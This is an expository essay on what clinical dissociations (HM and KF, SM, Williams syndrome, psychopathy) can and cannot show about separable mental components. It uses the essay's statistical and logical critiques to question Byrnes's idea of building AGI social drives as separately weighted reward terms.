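# Limits of inferring engineering components from clinical dissociations

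## The inference from patients to design, and its assumptions

Clinical dissociations are cases in which a person lacks one mental capacity, or has very little of it, but keeps others. Neurologists began using such cases in the second half of the nineteenth century to work out what parts the normal mind has. Some AI safety researchers now also use them as hints about how to build an artificial mind. Roughly, they argue that some people show little concern for others but can still hold down jobs, learn science and carry out long plans, while other people greet every stranger as a friend even though some of their other abilities are low. They conclude that the social drives must be separate parts of the mind, and that a designer could include each one in an artificial system, omit it, or adjust its strength.

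The argument uses the behaviour of a few unusual people to draw conclusions about the source code of a machine that does not exist yet. It is attractive because nobody knows how to write code for compassion, and if patients revealed which parts compassion needs, engineers would have a shorter list of things to build. The argument relies on several assumptions, most of which psychologists have debated for decades, mainly in work on memory and language.

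### Byrnes's comparison of clinical groups

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, gives a clear example of the inference. He works on what he calls brain-like AGI, a hypothetical form of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do) that learns by algorithms similar to the human brain's. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he writes that the source code of such a system has a slot for a reward function, and that programmers can fill this slot with whatever they like.

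A reward function is the rule that scores what happens to a learning agent. The agent changes so as to score higher, and in this way the rule shapes what the agent comes to want. One and the same learning program can become strong at chess or at Go, depending on which game earns it the reward. In the simplest case the rule is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where each r is a reward term, a separately written part that scores one kind of event, and each w sets how much that part counts. Setting a weight to zero removes the term. Nothing obliges a programmer to write the rule as a sum, but the hope of including, omitting and adjusting drives one by one fits this form best.

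Byrnes thinks humans have a reward function too, one that treats pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. He calls such built-in preferences innate drives. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (2026), he asks which innate drives an AGI would need. Some are probably necessary for a system to become intelligent at all, and he considers curiosity the most likely example. A programmer could invent others from nothing, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance. Typical humans also have social instincts, including sympathy, guilt, loyalty and a sense of fairness, and Byrnes looks at people to decide whether intelligence depends on these instincts.

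Byrnes begins with "high-functioning sociopaths", a couple of whom he has known well. They understood language, mathematics and technology, and they made elaborate plans that worked. Anyone would call a machine that could do the same an AGI. He adds people with autism, people with schizophrenia, and a patient known as SM, who has no amygdala. He argues that all these people have general intelligence, but their social drives differ greatly between groups. He therefore finds it "very hard to believe" that any aspect of the social instincts is essential to general intelligence, and he leaves open whether they even help.

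He suggests that everyone has the same basic circuitry, with many adjustable settings for how strong each drive is, and that a setting can be so low that the drive is practically absent. In a footnote he calls the idea that these groups have differently built brains evolutionarily implausible.

A single capable person who lacks a given social drive is enough to show that intelligence can do without that drive, so even informal acquaintance with a few sociopaths is some evidence. But Byrnes grants that sociopaths keep some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than toys. And several groups, each weak in a different drive, do not show that a mind could manage without all of those drives at once, because it might tolerate the loss of any one but not of several together.

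The other claim is that each drive is a part with its own setting, so that a designer could install sympathy and leave out spite. Byrnes wants to do something similar. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he considers giving an AGI rewards for sympathy and approval while omitting the ones behind schadenfreude and picking fights, though he warns that the same drives may produce other behaviour in a machine. He bases this plan mostly on a theory of the brain's reward circuit. The clinical comparison alone could not support it, because a person can come to lack sympathy in many ways, and only some of them involve a separate setting for sympathy.

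### Three conditions

Clinicians describe their cases by lesion and by phenotype. A lesion is an area of tissue damaged by a stroke, injury, operation or disease. A phenotype is the observable profile of a person or condition, including behaviour. Three conditions often come up when people reason from patients to social drives.

Williams syndrome is a rare genetic condition caused by the loss of about two dozen genes from one copy of chromosome 7. People with it tend to approach strangers eagerly and take an unusual interest in faces. Most also have an intellectual disability, with particular trouble in spatial tasks such as copying a pattern of blocks.

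The amygdala is a small cluster of cell groups deep in each temporal lobe. In a few people, disease has destroyed both amygdalae but spared most of the surrounding brain. The most famous is SM, whom researchers know mainly for how little fear she shows. Byrnes describes her as more or less lacking negative social emotions.

Psychopathy is a personality profile that clinicians assess from interviews and records. Its features are callousness, shallow emotion, a lack of remorse and, often, a history of exploiting or harming people. No known lesion or gene defines it. Byrnes uses the word "sociopath", a looser everyday term for much the same sort of person.

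### HM, KF and the double dissociation

A dissociation means that a person does markedly worse on one task than on another, compared with what is usual among healthy people. A single dissociation is weak evidence for separate parts, because the failed task may just be harder. Neuropsychologists therefore value double dissociations, in which two people or groups show opposite dissociations on the same two tasks. If one patient fails the first task but manages the second, and another patient does the reverse, difficulty alone cannot easily explain both results.

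The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the idea of double dissociation in 1955. He wanted to know where in the brain a function is located, so he required the two patients to have damage in different places. Later researchers dropped this requirement because they were more interested in the parts of the mind than in where those parts are. The philosopher Martin Davies traces this history in *Double Dissociation* (2010) and illustrates it with two memory patients known as HM and KF.

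Surgeons had removed parts of HM's medial temporal lobes on both sides, and afterwards he could not commit new events to long-term memory. His short-term memory was intact, and he could repeat six digits in order and five in reverse. KF had a severe head injury that damaged his left parietal lobe, which is higher up and further back than the area removed from HM. When an examiner presented two digits, KF could recall only the first, and he also did poorly with letters and words. Yet he performed normally on a standard test of forming long-term memories, learning pairs of associated items at a normal rate.

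In the 1960s most psychologists held that information reaches long-term memory by way of short-term memory. HM's case fit this view, since long-term memory would need everything that short-term memory needs plus something else, which his surgery had removed. KF's case did not fit, because damage to his short-term memory should have impaired his long-term memory too. When Elizabeth Warrington first told her colleague Tim Shallice about KF, he replied that the case was theoretically impossible. Their published studies of KF helped shift opinion towards models in which information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken material. In these models, HM and KF each lost a component that the other kept.

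The inference worked here under favourable conditions, because two explicit models were competing and one of them excluded KF's pattern. Davies describes a similar case from reading research. The patient GR read "guilty" aloud as "hangman", getting the rough meaning but none of the sounds, at a time when the leading theory held that readers must turn print into sound before they can reach its meaning. We learn less from finding a pattern that no serious theory excludes, and it is much harder to name an explicit model of social motivation that rules out a sociable person with poor spatial skills or a clever person without remorse.

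Even a double dissociation does not logically prove that two components are separate, but Davies thinks that critics who object on this ground are attacking a rule few practitioners ever held. He treats the argument as inference to the best explanation, the ordinary scientific practice of favouring the theory that best accounts for the evidence while admitting that others might also account for it. On this view, patient data need only shift the balance of support between competing theories. This is a fair defence, but it means that anyone who claims a social drive is a separate component must compare that explanation of the data with the alternatives.

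### Modularity, subtractivity and universality

Cognitive neuropsychology is the field that draws conclusions of this kind. *Cognitive Neuropsychology twenty years on* (2006), by Alfonso Caramazza and Max Coltheart, defines it as the study of people with acquired or developmental cognitive impairments in order to learn about normal cognition. Acquired disorders damage a system that has already formed, while developmental disorders alter how it forms. Researchers in the field have been unusually open about their assumptions, three of which matter most for social drives.

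Modularity is the assumption that the mind has parts that each make a partly independent contribution and can in principle fail alone, like the units of a stereo system. Coltheart holds a strong version from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which modules are specialised and largely closed off from the rest of what a person knows. Caramazza assumes only that the mind is made up of relatively autonomous parts, and both agree that progress does not require more. Their example is the study of how people form beliefs, where neuropsychologists have made progress even though Fodor placed belief outside the modules and beyond the reach of science. Only the weaker version is plausible for something like sympathy, which draws on nearly everything one knows about the other person.

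The inference also requires the mind's components to be separable in brain tissue. If two components share the same patch of cortex, damage will affect both, and no patient will show that they are distinct. Simon Fischer-Baum and Giulia Campana list this as a separate assumption, called anatomical modularity, in *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology* (2017).

Subtractivity, which Caramazza calls transparency, is the assumption that damage removes or weakens components and adds no new ones. Without it, a patient's mind might be a new arrangement that works on its own principles, and studying it would tell us little about the mind before the injury. Critics point out that brains reorganise after damage, sometimes on a large scale. Fischer-Baum and Campana reply that a reorganised brain need not mean a reorganised mind. Readers normally depend on an area at the back of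 the left hemisphere to recognise written words. When a stroke destroys it, scans often show extra activity in the matching area on the right. The old function may have moved there, the patient may be relying on a weaker route that all readers possess, or the extra activity may even interfere with reading. None of these explanations requires the mind to have gained a new kind of component.

That reply reasonably puts the burden of proof on the critics, but it does not show that subtractivity is true. Fischer-Baum and Campana say the best support for the assumptions is the success of the research built on them, and much of that success is in language and memory. *Anatomical Modularity of Verbal Working Memory?* (2017), a study of another patient with a selective short-term memory loss, found that reasoning by subtraction worked for short-term memory of speech sounds, but acknowledged that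 executive functions, such as planning, might behave differently. Social motivation is very different from both. Someone born with Williams syndrome also never had a fully developed typical system for damage to subtract from, so an argument from that condition needs a different assumption, residual normality, which is that when one component fails to develop, the rest still develop as usual.

Universality is the assumption that all healthy people share the same component structure, though a given component may work better in some people than in others. Caramazza and Coltheart explain why the field needs this assumption. If a system has n components and m pathways between them, and damage can strike or spare each one independently, there are 2^(m+n) possible patterns of impairment. Ten components and ten pathways give more than a million patterns, so in practice every patient is unique. Two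 patients can provide evidence on the same question only because they are assumed to have had the same system before they fell ill.

The snowflake argument is a problem for comparisons like Byrnes's. If patients with one diagnosis differ in what has gone wrong, their average describes none of them. Caramazza and Coltheart recommend studying single symptoms in single people, and they cite Broca's aphasia as a warning. Early researchers attributed this language disorder to damage in one grammar system that served both speaking and understanding. Later, some patients turned out to have trouble with grammar only in speaking, and others only in understanding. The trouble in speaking soon had to be divided too, because some patients lost small function words but kept word endings, while others did the opposite. Psychopathy and autism are also syndromes, meaning bundles of symptoms under one name.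 Caramazza and Coltheart do accept group studies as useful preliminary work in a young field, and the study of social drives is still young.

In *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy*, the neuropsychologist Elkhonon Goldberg raises a sharper objection to universality. One patient with a certain pattern proves that the pattern can exist, but not that all or even most minds have the structure it suggests. Such a case matters a great deal if everyone had thought the pattern impossible, but otherwise it matters little by itself. Goldberg argues that researchers generalize from one patient to everyone by tacitly assuming that lesions vary a lot from person to person and that healthy minds hardly vary at all. KF matters because psychologists had thought his pattern impossible. Byrnes's capable sociopath also matters as evidence against the belief that intelligence needs a conscience, but is much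 weaker evidence about how conscience is structured in everybody else.

Caramazza and Coltheart assume that healthy people share a common structure. Byrnes makes the even larger assumption that the clinical groups share it too, and he explains their differences by the strength of the drives. If he is right, the designer's counterpart to psychopathy is a very small weight in the reward function rather than a deleted line of code.

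### From scores to a reward term

Suppose a group of people scores low on a test of concern for others but normally on a test of reasoning. Four assumptions have to hold before a designer can conclude from this that sympathy should have its own reward term.

1. The scores have to show a dissociation. If the concern test is merely less reliable, or if many healthy people have gaps just as wide, there is nothing to explain.

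2. The dissociation has to come from a component for concern. It might come from damage to one shared system on which the two tests depend to different degrees.

3. The typical brain has to contain that component as well. A brain that has developed unusually from the start may have settled into an arrangement that no typical adult shares, and then its divisions are its own.

4. The component has to do the work of a reward term. A person who never notices distress will not act to relieve it, however strong the wish to help would have been, and the fault in that case lies in perception. SM raises this problem for Byrnes in particular. He counts the amygdala among the parts of the brain that learn, and he places the innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem, which are not the parts that SM is missing.

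Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold. HM and KF meet the first three about as well as any pair of patients ever has, but nobody would write short-term memory into a reward function, because it is a store, not a drive. A failed condition is not evidence against the design itself, since a programmer can write sympathy as a separate term whether or not it is separate in any human brain. But it does mean that patients no longer give a reason to expect the term to work.

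## From test scores to a dissociation

A claim that someone lacks concern for others but reasons normally often rests on two test scores. Tests use different scales, so researchers convert each score into standard deviations above or below the average of healthy people. The standard deviation measures how widely scores spread. Only about 2% of healthy people score more than two standard deviations below the average, and neuropsychologists have often used that point, or one close to it, as a cut-off for impairment.

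By the conventional rule, a patient shows a dissociation if one score falls below the cut-off and the other does not. Someone who scores −2.1 on a test of concern and −1.9 on a test of reasoning would qualify. But this person does badly on both tests, and the scores are only 0.2 standard deviations apart, a smaller gap than most healthy people have between almost any two of their abilities. The rule also treats a failure to prove that reasoning is impaired as proof that it is normal.

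### Testing the gap itself

The psychologist John Crawford and the statistician Paul Garthwaite added a further requirement, that the gap between the two scores must itself be unusual. Their method starts by comparing the patient with a control group of healthy people, which is often small. Rittmo and McIntosh, in *The R package singcar*, a guide to free software for these tests, give the formula for a modified t-test:

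t = (x − m) / (s√((n + 1)/n)),

where x is the patient's score, m and s are the average and standard deviation of the controls, and n is the number of controls. Researchers used to treat m and s as if they described the whole healthy population. But a small sample underestimates the population's spread more often than it overestimates it, and this makes patients look more abnormal than they are. The modified test allows for the uncertainty. With five controls, a patient two standard deviations below their average gets a t of −1.83, which means that about 7% of healthy people would probably score lower still. The older calculation gives 2%.

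One of Rittmo and McIntosh's examples is DF, a patient whose brain damage left her unable to recognise shapes by sight. When two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier to most people, and researchers expected DF to be less prone to this illusion when she had only visual cues to size. Her score was 1.75 standard deviations below the average of 28 controls. An estimated 4.8% of healthy people would score lower, so she just meets the usual 5% criterion. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 12%, and at the upper end one healthy person in eight would score lower than she did.

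To judge the gap between two scores, a researcher also needs to know the correlation r between scores on the two tasks in healthy people. It is 1 if a person's score on one task perfectly predicts their score on the other, and 0 if one score doesn't help predict the other. Each standardised score has a variance of 1, so their difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2r and a standard deviation of √(2 − 2r).

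Suppose a patient's two scores are 1.5 standard deviations apart. If r = 0.8, the differences between healthy people's two scores have a standard deviation of 0.63. The patient's gap is 2.4 times that, and only about 2% of healthy people have one as large in either direction. If r = 0.2, the standard deviation is 1.26, the patient's gap is only 1.2 times that, and about 24% of healthy people have one at least as large. The same gap therefore needs a special explanation only when r = 0.8. Even at that correlation, about three quarters of healthy people have a wider gap than the patient who scored −2.1 and −1.9.

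*Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) makes the same point with two imaginary men. Charlie has extreme scores on two measures, and Fred is fairly close to average on both. If the measures are unrelated, Charlie is the unusual case. If they correlate at 0.9, Charlie's scores fit the usual pattern and Fred's do not, because his differ from each other more than scores on such closely linked measures normally do.

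In practice the researcher has to estimate the averages, the spreads and the correlation from the same few controls. Crawford and Garthwaite devised an approximate test that allows for this. In simulations with only five controls, its false positive rate barely exceeded the intended level. The test does much worse when a patient has severe and equal deficits on both tasks. If the true scores are both −8 and the control sample underestimates one task's spread by 10%, that score becomes −8.9, creating a false gap between the two. Rittmo and McIntosh report error rates as high as 35% for such patients, and this problem led Crawford and Garthwaite to develop Bayesian versions of the test.

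The conventional rule is even worse. In *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations*, Crawford and Garthwaite simulated people whose true abilities they knew. The conventional rule produced many false dissociations among healthy people and among patients with equal deficits on both tasks. The new criteria kept errors low for the healthy people and acceptable for the patients. If a patient's true level on both tasks is exactly at the conventional rule's cut-off, and chance errors affect the two scores independently, each score is as likely to land above the cut-off as below it, so half of such patients will appear to have a selective loss.

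### Real dissociations that the tests miss

Crawford and Garthwaite's main concern was to avoid false positives. McIntosh, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, has argued that the field paid far less attention to false negatives. A test's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect, and for single patients it is low. Rittmo and McIntosh calculate that with 16 controls, a one-tailed test has a 58% chance of detecting a deficit of two standard deviations. With 15 controls and a correlation of 0.5 between the tasks, the difference test has a power of about 60% for a patient expected to score 2 standard deviations below average on one task and 0.5 above average on the other.

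Recruiting more controls adds little statistical power. A larger sample makes a group average more precise, but a single patient has to stand out from the ordinary variation among healthy people, which doesn't shrink as more of them are tested. In Rittmo and McIntosh's example, each control after the fifteenth adds less than half a percentage point of power, and even an unlimited number would raise it only to about 64%. These figures assume that the patient's score varies around its expected value as much as healthy people's scores vary, so measuring the patient more consistently would help more than adding controls.

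Failing to find a dissociation is weak evidence that two capacities belong together. If nobody has reported a patient who lost sympathy but kept guilt, such patients may not exist, or researchers may have tested a few and missed the dissociation.

McIntosh proposes a partial remedy in *Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology*. The usual criteria distinguish a classical dissociation, with a deficit on only one task, from a strong one, with deficits on both tasks but a much larger deficit on one. McIntosh argues that only an unusually large gap between the two tasks is logically necessary. In simulations, dropping the other requirements raised power while keeping false positives under control. McIntosh would report the size of the gap instead of classifying the dissociation. This also avoids misclassification, which Crawford and Garthwaite found in *Detecting dissociations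 in single-case studies* when their tests often labeled strong dissociations as classical.

Measuring the gap between two capacities makes sense if the question is whether they can be separated. But a designer who is asking whether intelligence can persist without concern for others needs to know how well the patient reasons. A patient could have a very large gap between concern and reasoning and still reason too poorly to hold down a job.

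### Ceilings, floors and noisy tests

All these calculations take the scores at face value. On an easy test, nearly every healthy person may score close to 100% (a ceiling effect). If the average is 98 and the standard deviation is 1, a patient who makes three more mistakes out of 100 than average is three standard deviations below normal. On a harder test with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, three extra mistakes would put the same patient only 0.3 standard deviations below normal. The gap between the two results may be due more to the difficulty of the tests than to the patient.

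A hard test can create the opposite problem, a floor effect. If healthy people average 30% with a standard deviation of 15, a score of zero is only two standard deviations below average, and nobody can score lower. A patient who has lost the ability completely gets the same score as one who retains some of it but still fails every item.

Scores near a ceiling also violate the modified t-test's assumption that healthy people's scores follow a bell curve. *Testing for a deficit in single-case studies* (2006) simulated small control groups whose scores were lopsided and included more extreme values than a bell curve would. The false-positive rate, which should have been 5%, reached almost 10% for the modified test and over 14% for the older method.

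Tests also differ in reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than chance. Suppose a patient's true deficit is 2.5 standard deviations in both concern and reasoning. On a test with a reliability of 0.9, the expected score is −2.5 × √0.9, or about −2.4. On a test with a reliability of 0.5, it is about −1.8, because chance variation among the healthy people makes the deficit look smaller. With a cut-off of −2, the patient seems to have lost only the ability that the more reliable test measures. Averaging over many similar patients would not remove this error, because all of them would show it.

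If the test of concern is the less reliable one, the bias will tend to make concern look better preserved than it is, so it does not explain why a group would score low on concern and normally on reasoning. In a single patient, though, chance can push the scores apart in either direction. Bates and colleagues add that unreliable measures correlate less with each other, which makes false dissociations more likely.

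They recommend comparing patients with a large, unselected group of other patients, because healthy people who rarely make mistakes reveal little about how a test behaves when ability declines. Their data came from two groups at a hospital in Rome: 204 people tested for language problems and 146 tested for neglect, a failure to notice things on one side of space. Methods that ignored the correlation between tests missed many patients with a dissociation, especially when the correlation was high. Different methods also identified different people.

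Patients' scores on different tests are often correlated because some patients have much more severe brain damage than others. A gap between two scores that would be ordinary among healthy people can therefore be unusual among patients. Researchers can use Bates and colleagues' method to find out whether a gap is unusual among patients, but they still need healthy controls to find out whether it is abnormal. Choosing a comparison group is even harder for developmental conditions, and researchers often match people by mental age instead of actual age.

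### Striking cases

Researchers write up a patient because the pattern is surprising, and they rarely publish cases in which all abilities have declined together. Suppose a clinic gives two tests to 500 patients, none of whom has a real dissociation, and looks for gaps that occur in only 1% of people. It should still find about five. If it publishes the most dramatic one, readers will see a result that looks very unlikely to be due to chance and will never hear about the other 499 patients. Giving more tests increases the number of false dissociations. Ten tests form 45 pairs, so at the 5% level a healthy person will on average have more than two "abnormal" gaps.

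One safeguard is to require stronger evidence when testing many people. Rouse, Halai and colleagues (2024), in *Social-semantic knowledge in frontotemporal dementia and after anterior temporal lobe resection*, looked for patients who had lost their understanding of social words but not of other words, or the reverse. Most had frontotemporal dementia, a disease of the frontal and temporal lobes that often changes social behaviour, and the rest had had surgery for epilepsy. The two sets of words were equally common and equally easy to picture. Because the researchers ran 56 single-patient comparisons, they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0009. The lower threshold protects well against chance findings but greatly reduces statistical power. Even with unlimited controls, a patient whose true gap was 2.5 times the usual spread of differences would pass it only about one time in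 five.

Retesting is a better safeguard where it is possible, because a gap that arose by chance will usually shrink the second time. Rittmo and McIntosh say a convincing dissociation should appear on several tasks that measure each ability, and on more than one occasion.

Selection also affects informal evidence, such as Byrnes's acquaintance with a couple of capable sociopaths. An AI researcher probably knows few people who reason badly, so his acquaintances cannot show how often low concern and poor reasoning occur together.

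### Single patients and group averages

Averaging across many patients reduces the influence of chance and of any one unusual patient. But Caramazza thinks it is usually illegitimate, and his doubts about syndromes such as Broca's aphasia apply here too. He argued in 1986, in a passage Davies quotes, that grouping patients "results in meaningless entities" unless their damage is the same in every respect that matters to the theory.

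Group averages can misrepresent individual patients. If five of ten patients score −3 on concern and 0 on reasoning, and the other five do the reverse, the group averages −1.5 on both tests. It appears to have a moderate general impairment, although every member has a large dissociation. Three or four extreme members can also produce an average gap between the tests that does not describe most people with the diagnosis.

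The main reply, from Goldberg, is that a single case may not describe most people either. Fellows (2012), in *Group studies in experimental neuropsychology*, argues that group studies and case series are an important way to check whether conclusions from individuals apply more widely. A case series gives many patients the same tests but keeps their results separate, so it can reveal the two opposite subgroups in the example above. Nickels, Howard and Best, in *On the use of different methodologies in cognitive neuropsychology*, note that researchers increasingly use this design, and in their subtitle they recommend drawing on several sources.

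Group studies also have far more power to detect modest effects. Even with unlimited controls, a one-tailed test has only about a 26% chance of detecting a deficit of one standard deviation in a single patient. A comparison of 24 patients who have that deficit on average with 24 healthy people has more than a 90% chance of detecting it.

Researchers can test patients individually and compare group averages using the same data. Mitchell, McIntosh and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of visually guided reaching in prodromal Alzheimer’s disease*, planned to test each patient for an abnormal error in reaching, and then check whether more patients were abnormal than the 5% expected by chance. Four abnormal patients in a group of 24 would be enough to show this. They also planned to compare the group averages. Counting abnormal patients can reveal a problem that affects only some of them, and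 comparing averages can detect a mild one that affects nearly all of them.

Caramazza's objection is strongest when someone uses an average to describe the structure of a mind. It is weaker when the question is whether two abilities tend to decline together, which researchers can answer only by studying a group. Rouse and colleagues found that deficits in social and non-social knowledge were highly correlated in frontotemporal dementia, and they concluded that both depend on one general system for concepts. The correlation is evidence against a separate store of social knowledge but does not rule one out, since the disease could damage two neighbouring systems at once.

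## From a dissociation to separate components

Different arrangements of the mind can produce a large gap between two abilities that shows up on several tests and is still there a year later. The usual explanation is that each ability depends on its own component and only one of the components was damaged. But in some of the other possible arrangements, a designer could not leave out any part without affecting both abilities.

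### Teuber's condition

Teuber started from the finding that damage to both temporal lobes impairs visual discrimination, the ability to tell things apart by sight. He wanted to know whether this ability depends on the temporal lobes alone, and whether the temporal lobes serve other abilities too. Davies recounts that Teuber took seriously the doubts of Karl Lashley, a psychologist who had studied rats with brain lesions. Lashley's rats had trouble with a complex maze after losing more than 15% of the cortex, wherever the damage was. They could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as half.

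A rat that has lost a third of its cortex will struggle with a complex maze but manage a simple one, because the complex maze requires more cortex. This does not show that rats have a separate organ for complex mazes. Similarly, if a patient with temporal damage fails at visual discrimination but can still tell objects apart by touch, the damaged region may serve both senses, with vision the more fragile of the two. Teuber therefore asked for a second patient, with damage elsewhere, who could tell objects apart by sight but not by touch, since the greater fragility of vision could not explain that pattern.

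Cognitive neuropsychologists dropped the condition that the two patients in a double dissociation have damage in different places. In *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, Ganis and Chater (1991) warn that without this condition, a double dissociation can be misleading about the underlying components. One reason is that the patients may have damage in the same place and differ only in how much they have lost.

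### One system, two levels of damage

Many people can walk but not run. Chater and Ganis (1991), in *Double dissociation and isolable cognitive processes*, point out that this is a single dissociation, and that it arises because running demands more of the same legs, heart and lungs. Shallice gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones. It would be odd to propose a separate system for rare words when they are just harder to read.

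Shallice calls such a result a resource artefact. He analysed the problem in a 1988 book, which he summarised in *Précis of From neuropsychology to mental structure* (Shallice, 1991). Each component has some working capacity, or resource, which damage reduces. Losing resource never improves performance, but may reduce it at different rates on different tasks.

Damage to a single system can produce two patients who look like opposites. Suppose two tasks depend on one system, and healthy people score 100% on both. Scores on task II fall in proportion to the damage, while scores on task I stay high under moderate damage and then drop sharply. Patient A has lost 30% of the system and scores 95% on task I and 70% on task II. Patient B has lost 80% and scores 10% on task I and 20% on task II. A does better on task I than on task II, and B does the reverse, so they meet a loose definition of a double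 dissociation. But both tasks depend on the same system, and A scores higher than B on both.

Shallice's remedy is to compare the patients with each other on each task and look for a crossover, where A does better on task I and B does better on task II. A single system of the kind he describes cannot produce a crossover, because the patient with less of the resource can't do better on either task. This method also avoids comparing percentages from different tests. In the example, B's apparent strength on task II is a 10-point difference between two unrelated scales, and a slightly harder task II would have removed it.

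Researchers sometimes use a different safeguard and require each patient to score in the normal range on the better task. Davies explains why this isn't enough. Suppose the cut-off is two standard deviations below average. A scores 0 on task I and −2.1 on task II, while B scores −4 on task I and −1.9 on task II. Each patient is normal on one task and impaired on the other, with a gap of 2.1 between the two scores. But the patients are only 0.2 apart on task II, which could easily be measurement error. If their true levels on task II are the same, a single system can explain both patients' scores, with mild damage in A and severe damage in B.

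### A crossover without a part for each task

A reliable crossover rules out a single resource that helps both tasks. It does not follow that each task has a component to itself. Suppose there are two components, m₁ and m₂, each with a value of 1 in a healthy person, and both tasks use both of them:

task I = 0.8m₁ + 0.2m₂

task II = 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₂

If damage halves m₁, the scores are 0.6 on task I and 0.9 on task II. If damage halves m₂ instead, they are 0.9 and 0.6. This is a perfect crossover, and a researcher might well label m₁ "the task I module". But if a designer relied on that label and removed m₁ to eliminate task I, the task I score would still be 0.2, and the task II score would drop to 0.8.

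The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this objection against Shallice with an example in which one module handles rectangles more easily than ovals and a second does the reverse. In *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, Glymour (1994) also asked which mental structures researchers could tell apart if they had as many patients as they liked. One of his cases has two kinds of input and two kinds of output, which combine to make four abilities. For example, a person might hear or read a word, then say it or write it down. Each ability could have its own pathway, or all four could pass through a single hub.

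If any damage to the hub abolishes every ability that uses it, then the case of a patient who has lost only the ability to write down heard words rules out the hub. This patient can still repeat heard words and copy written ones, so the hub and all its connections must be intact, which leaves nothing to explain the loss. But if writing down heard words demands more of the hub than the other three abilities do, slight damage to the hub can remove that ability alone, and the case no longer rules out the hub.

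Glymour concludes that researchers who accept Shallice's picture of resources can identify the structure only if they have strong independent evidence about how demanding each ability is. They have some such evidence for reading, since it is not hard to show that rare words are more difficult than common ones. It is much less clear how they could show that guilt demands more of a shared system than sympathy does.

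Other examples have even less to do with separate systems. Chater, in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the opposite allergy. People digest both foods with nearly all the same machinery, and only some small chemical steps differ, but someone who knew nothing of anatomy might infer from the allergies that each food has its own digestive system. An engineer who relied on that inference would needlessly duplicate the whole digestive tract.

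Chater also shows that a difference in backup strategies is enough to produce a double dissociation. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally use the legs and the right hand. A person with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left but cannot write with it. A person with injured legs can write sitting down but cannot reach the fruit. The injuries have opposite effects although both tasks normally use the same limbs. People also have many backup strategies for social behaviour. Someone who has lost sympathy may still behave considerately by following learned rules, so a behavioural test might record sympathy as spared.

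Shallice described a clean double dissociation that doesn't involve discrete parts. One patient with a blind spot may see perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15 degrees, while another shows the reverse. The cells that serve the two positions belong to one continuous map, so it makes little sense to call them separate subsystems. Concern for others might be continuous in a similar way. If it varied with how close a person felt to somebody, one patient could lose it for family and another for strangers without a separate module for each.

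### Reversed association and state-trace analysis

The crossover test assumes that more of a process is better for both tasks. Suppose a single trait, wariness, helps people spot cheats but makes it harder for them to make friends. A wary person and a trusting one will show a crossover even though they differ in only one trait.

*Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (Dunn and Kirsner, 1988) proposed a stricter test called reversed association. It requires one comparison in which scores on both tasks rise together and another in which one score rises while the other falls. As Kadlec and van Rooij explain in *Beyond Existence*, a single process cannot produce this pattern if each task's score always moves in one direction as the process gets stronger. The two scores would then always move together or always move in opposite directions. If wariness always helps with cheats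 and always hinders friendship, nobody can score higher than both the wary person and the trusting one on both tasks. A healthy person who does so shows that something besides this trade-off affects the scores.

State-trace analysis turns this idea into a general method. The researcher plots scores on one task against scores on the other, with one point for each group or condition, and checks whether all the points could lie on a single curve that always rises or always falls. If they could, one latent variable (a quantity that nobody observes directly, such as the strength of a memory) may be enough to explain them. Otherwise, either the explanation requires at least two latent variables, or one of the scores sometimes rises and sometimes falls as the latent variable increases.

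Individual patients can be used instead of groups. The table shows the method applied to three imaginary cases, each with two patients and a healthy person. Scores are percentages, and the points are ordered from lowest to highest score on task I.

| What differs between people | Scores on tasks I and II | Does task II always rise with task I? |
|---|---|---|
| The resource in one system | (10, 20), (95, 70), (100, 100) | Yes |
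| Two components that both tasks share | (60, 90), (90, 60), (100, 100) | No |
| Wariness, when a moderate amount is best for both tasks | (40, 80), (80, 40), (95, 95) | No |

The method gives the right answer for the first two cases and the wrong one for the third, where a single trait looks like two variables. The psychologist F. Gregory Ashby has raised this objection, arguing that many scores peak at a middle value of the variable behind them. Dunn, Kalish and Newell (2014), in *State-trace analysis can be an appropriate tool*, reply that a score that rises and then falls is a poor measure and researchers should look for a better one. For wariness, researchers could separately record how often each person accuses cheats and honest people. Both numbers rise steadily with wariness, so the three people would fall on one rising curve.

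That is good advice for a laboratory task, but it is harder to follow with a clinical scale that adds many kinds of answer into one total. This matters especially for Byrnes's picture, in which drives have adjustable settings. If too much and too little of one drive impair different social skills, two clinical groups at opposite extremes of that drive could look like evidence for two separate drives.

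Ashby's second objection is that state-trace analysis cannot distinguish one mental system from several, because a single system may contain several variables. A smoke alarm, for instance, has a sensitivity and a threshold for going off, and either can be wrong while the other is right. Dunn and colleagues agree. They say the analysis gives a minimum number of latent variables, and that no statistical method could count "systems", because psychologists have never agreed on what a system is. A designer should therefore not treat the number of variables as the number of parts to build.

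The variables also need not be free to vary separately. Dunn and Kirsner believed that a reversed association could arise only from functionally independent processes, meaning that neither fixes the value of the other. Kadlec and van Rooij found a counter-example. In it, performance on task I is the sum of two processes, p₁ + p₂, and p₂ always equals −p₁². Performance is then p₁ − p₁², which rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and falls after that. If performance on task II always rises with p₁, both tasks improve at first, and then task I gets worse while task II keeps improving. A designer hopes to change one drive without changing the other, but these two processes can't be changed separately.

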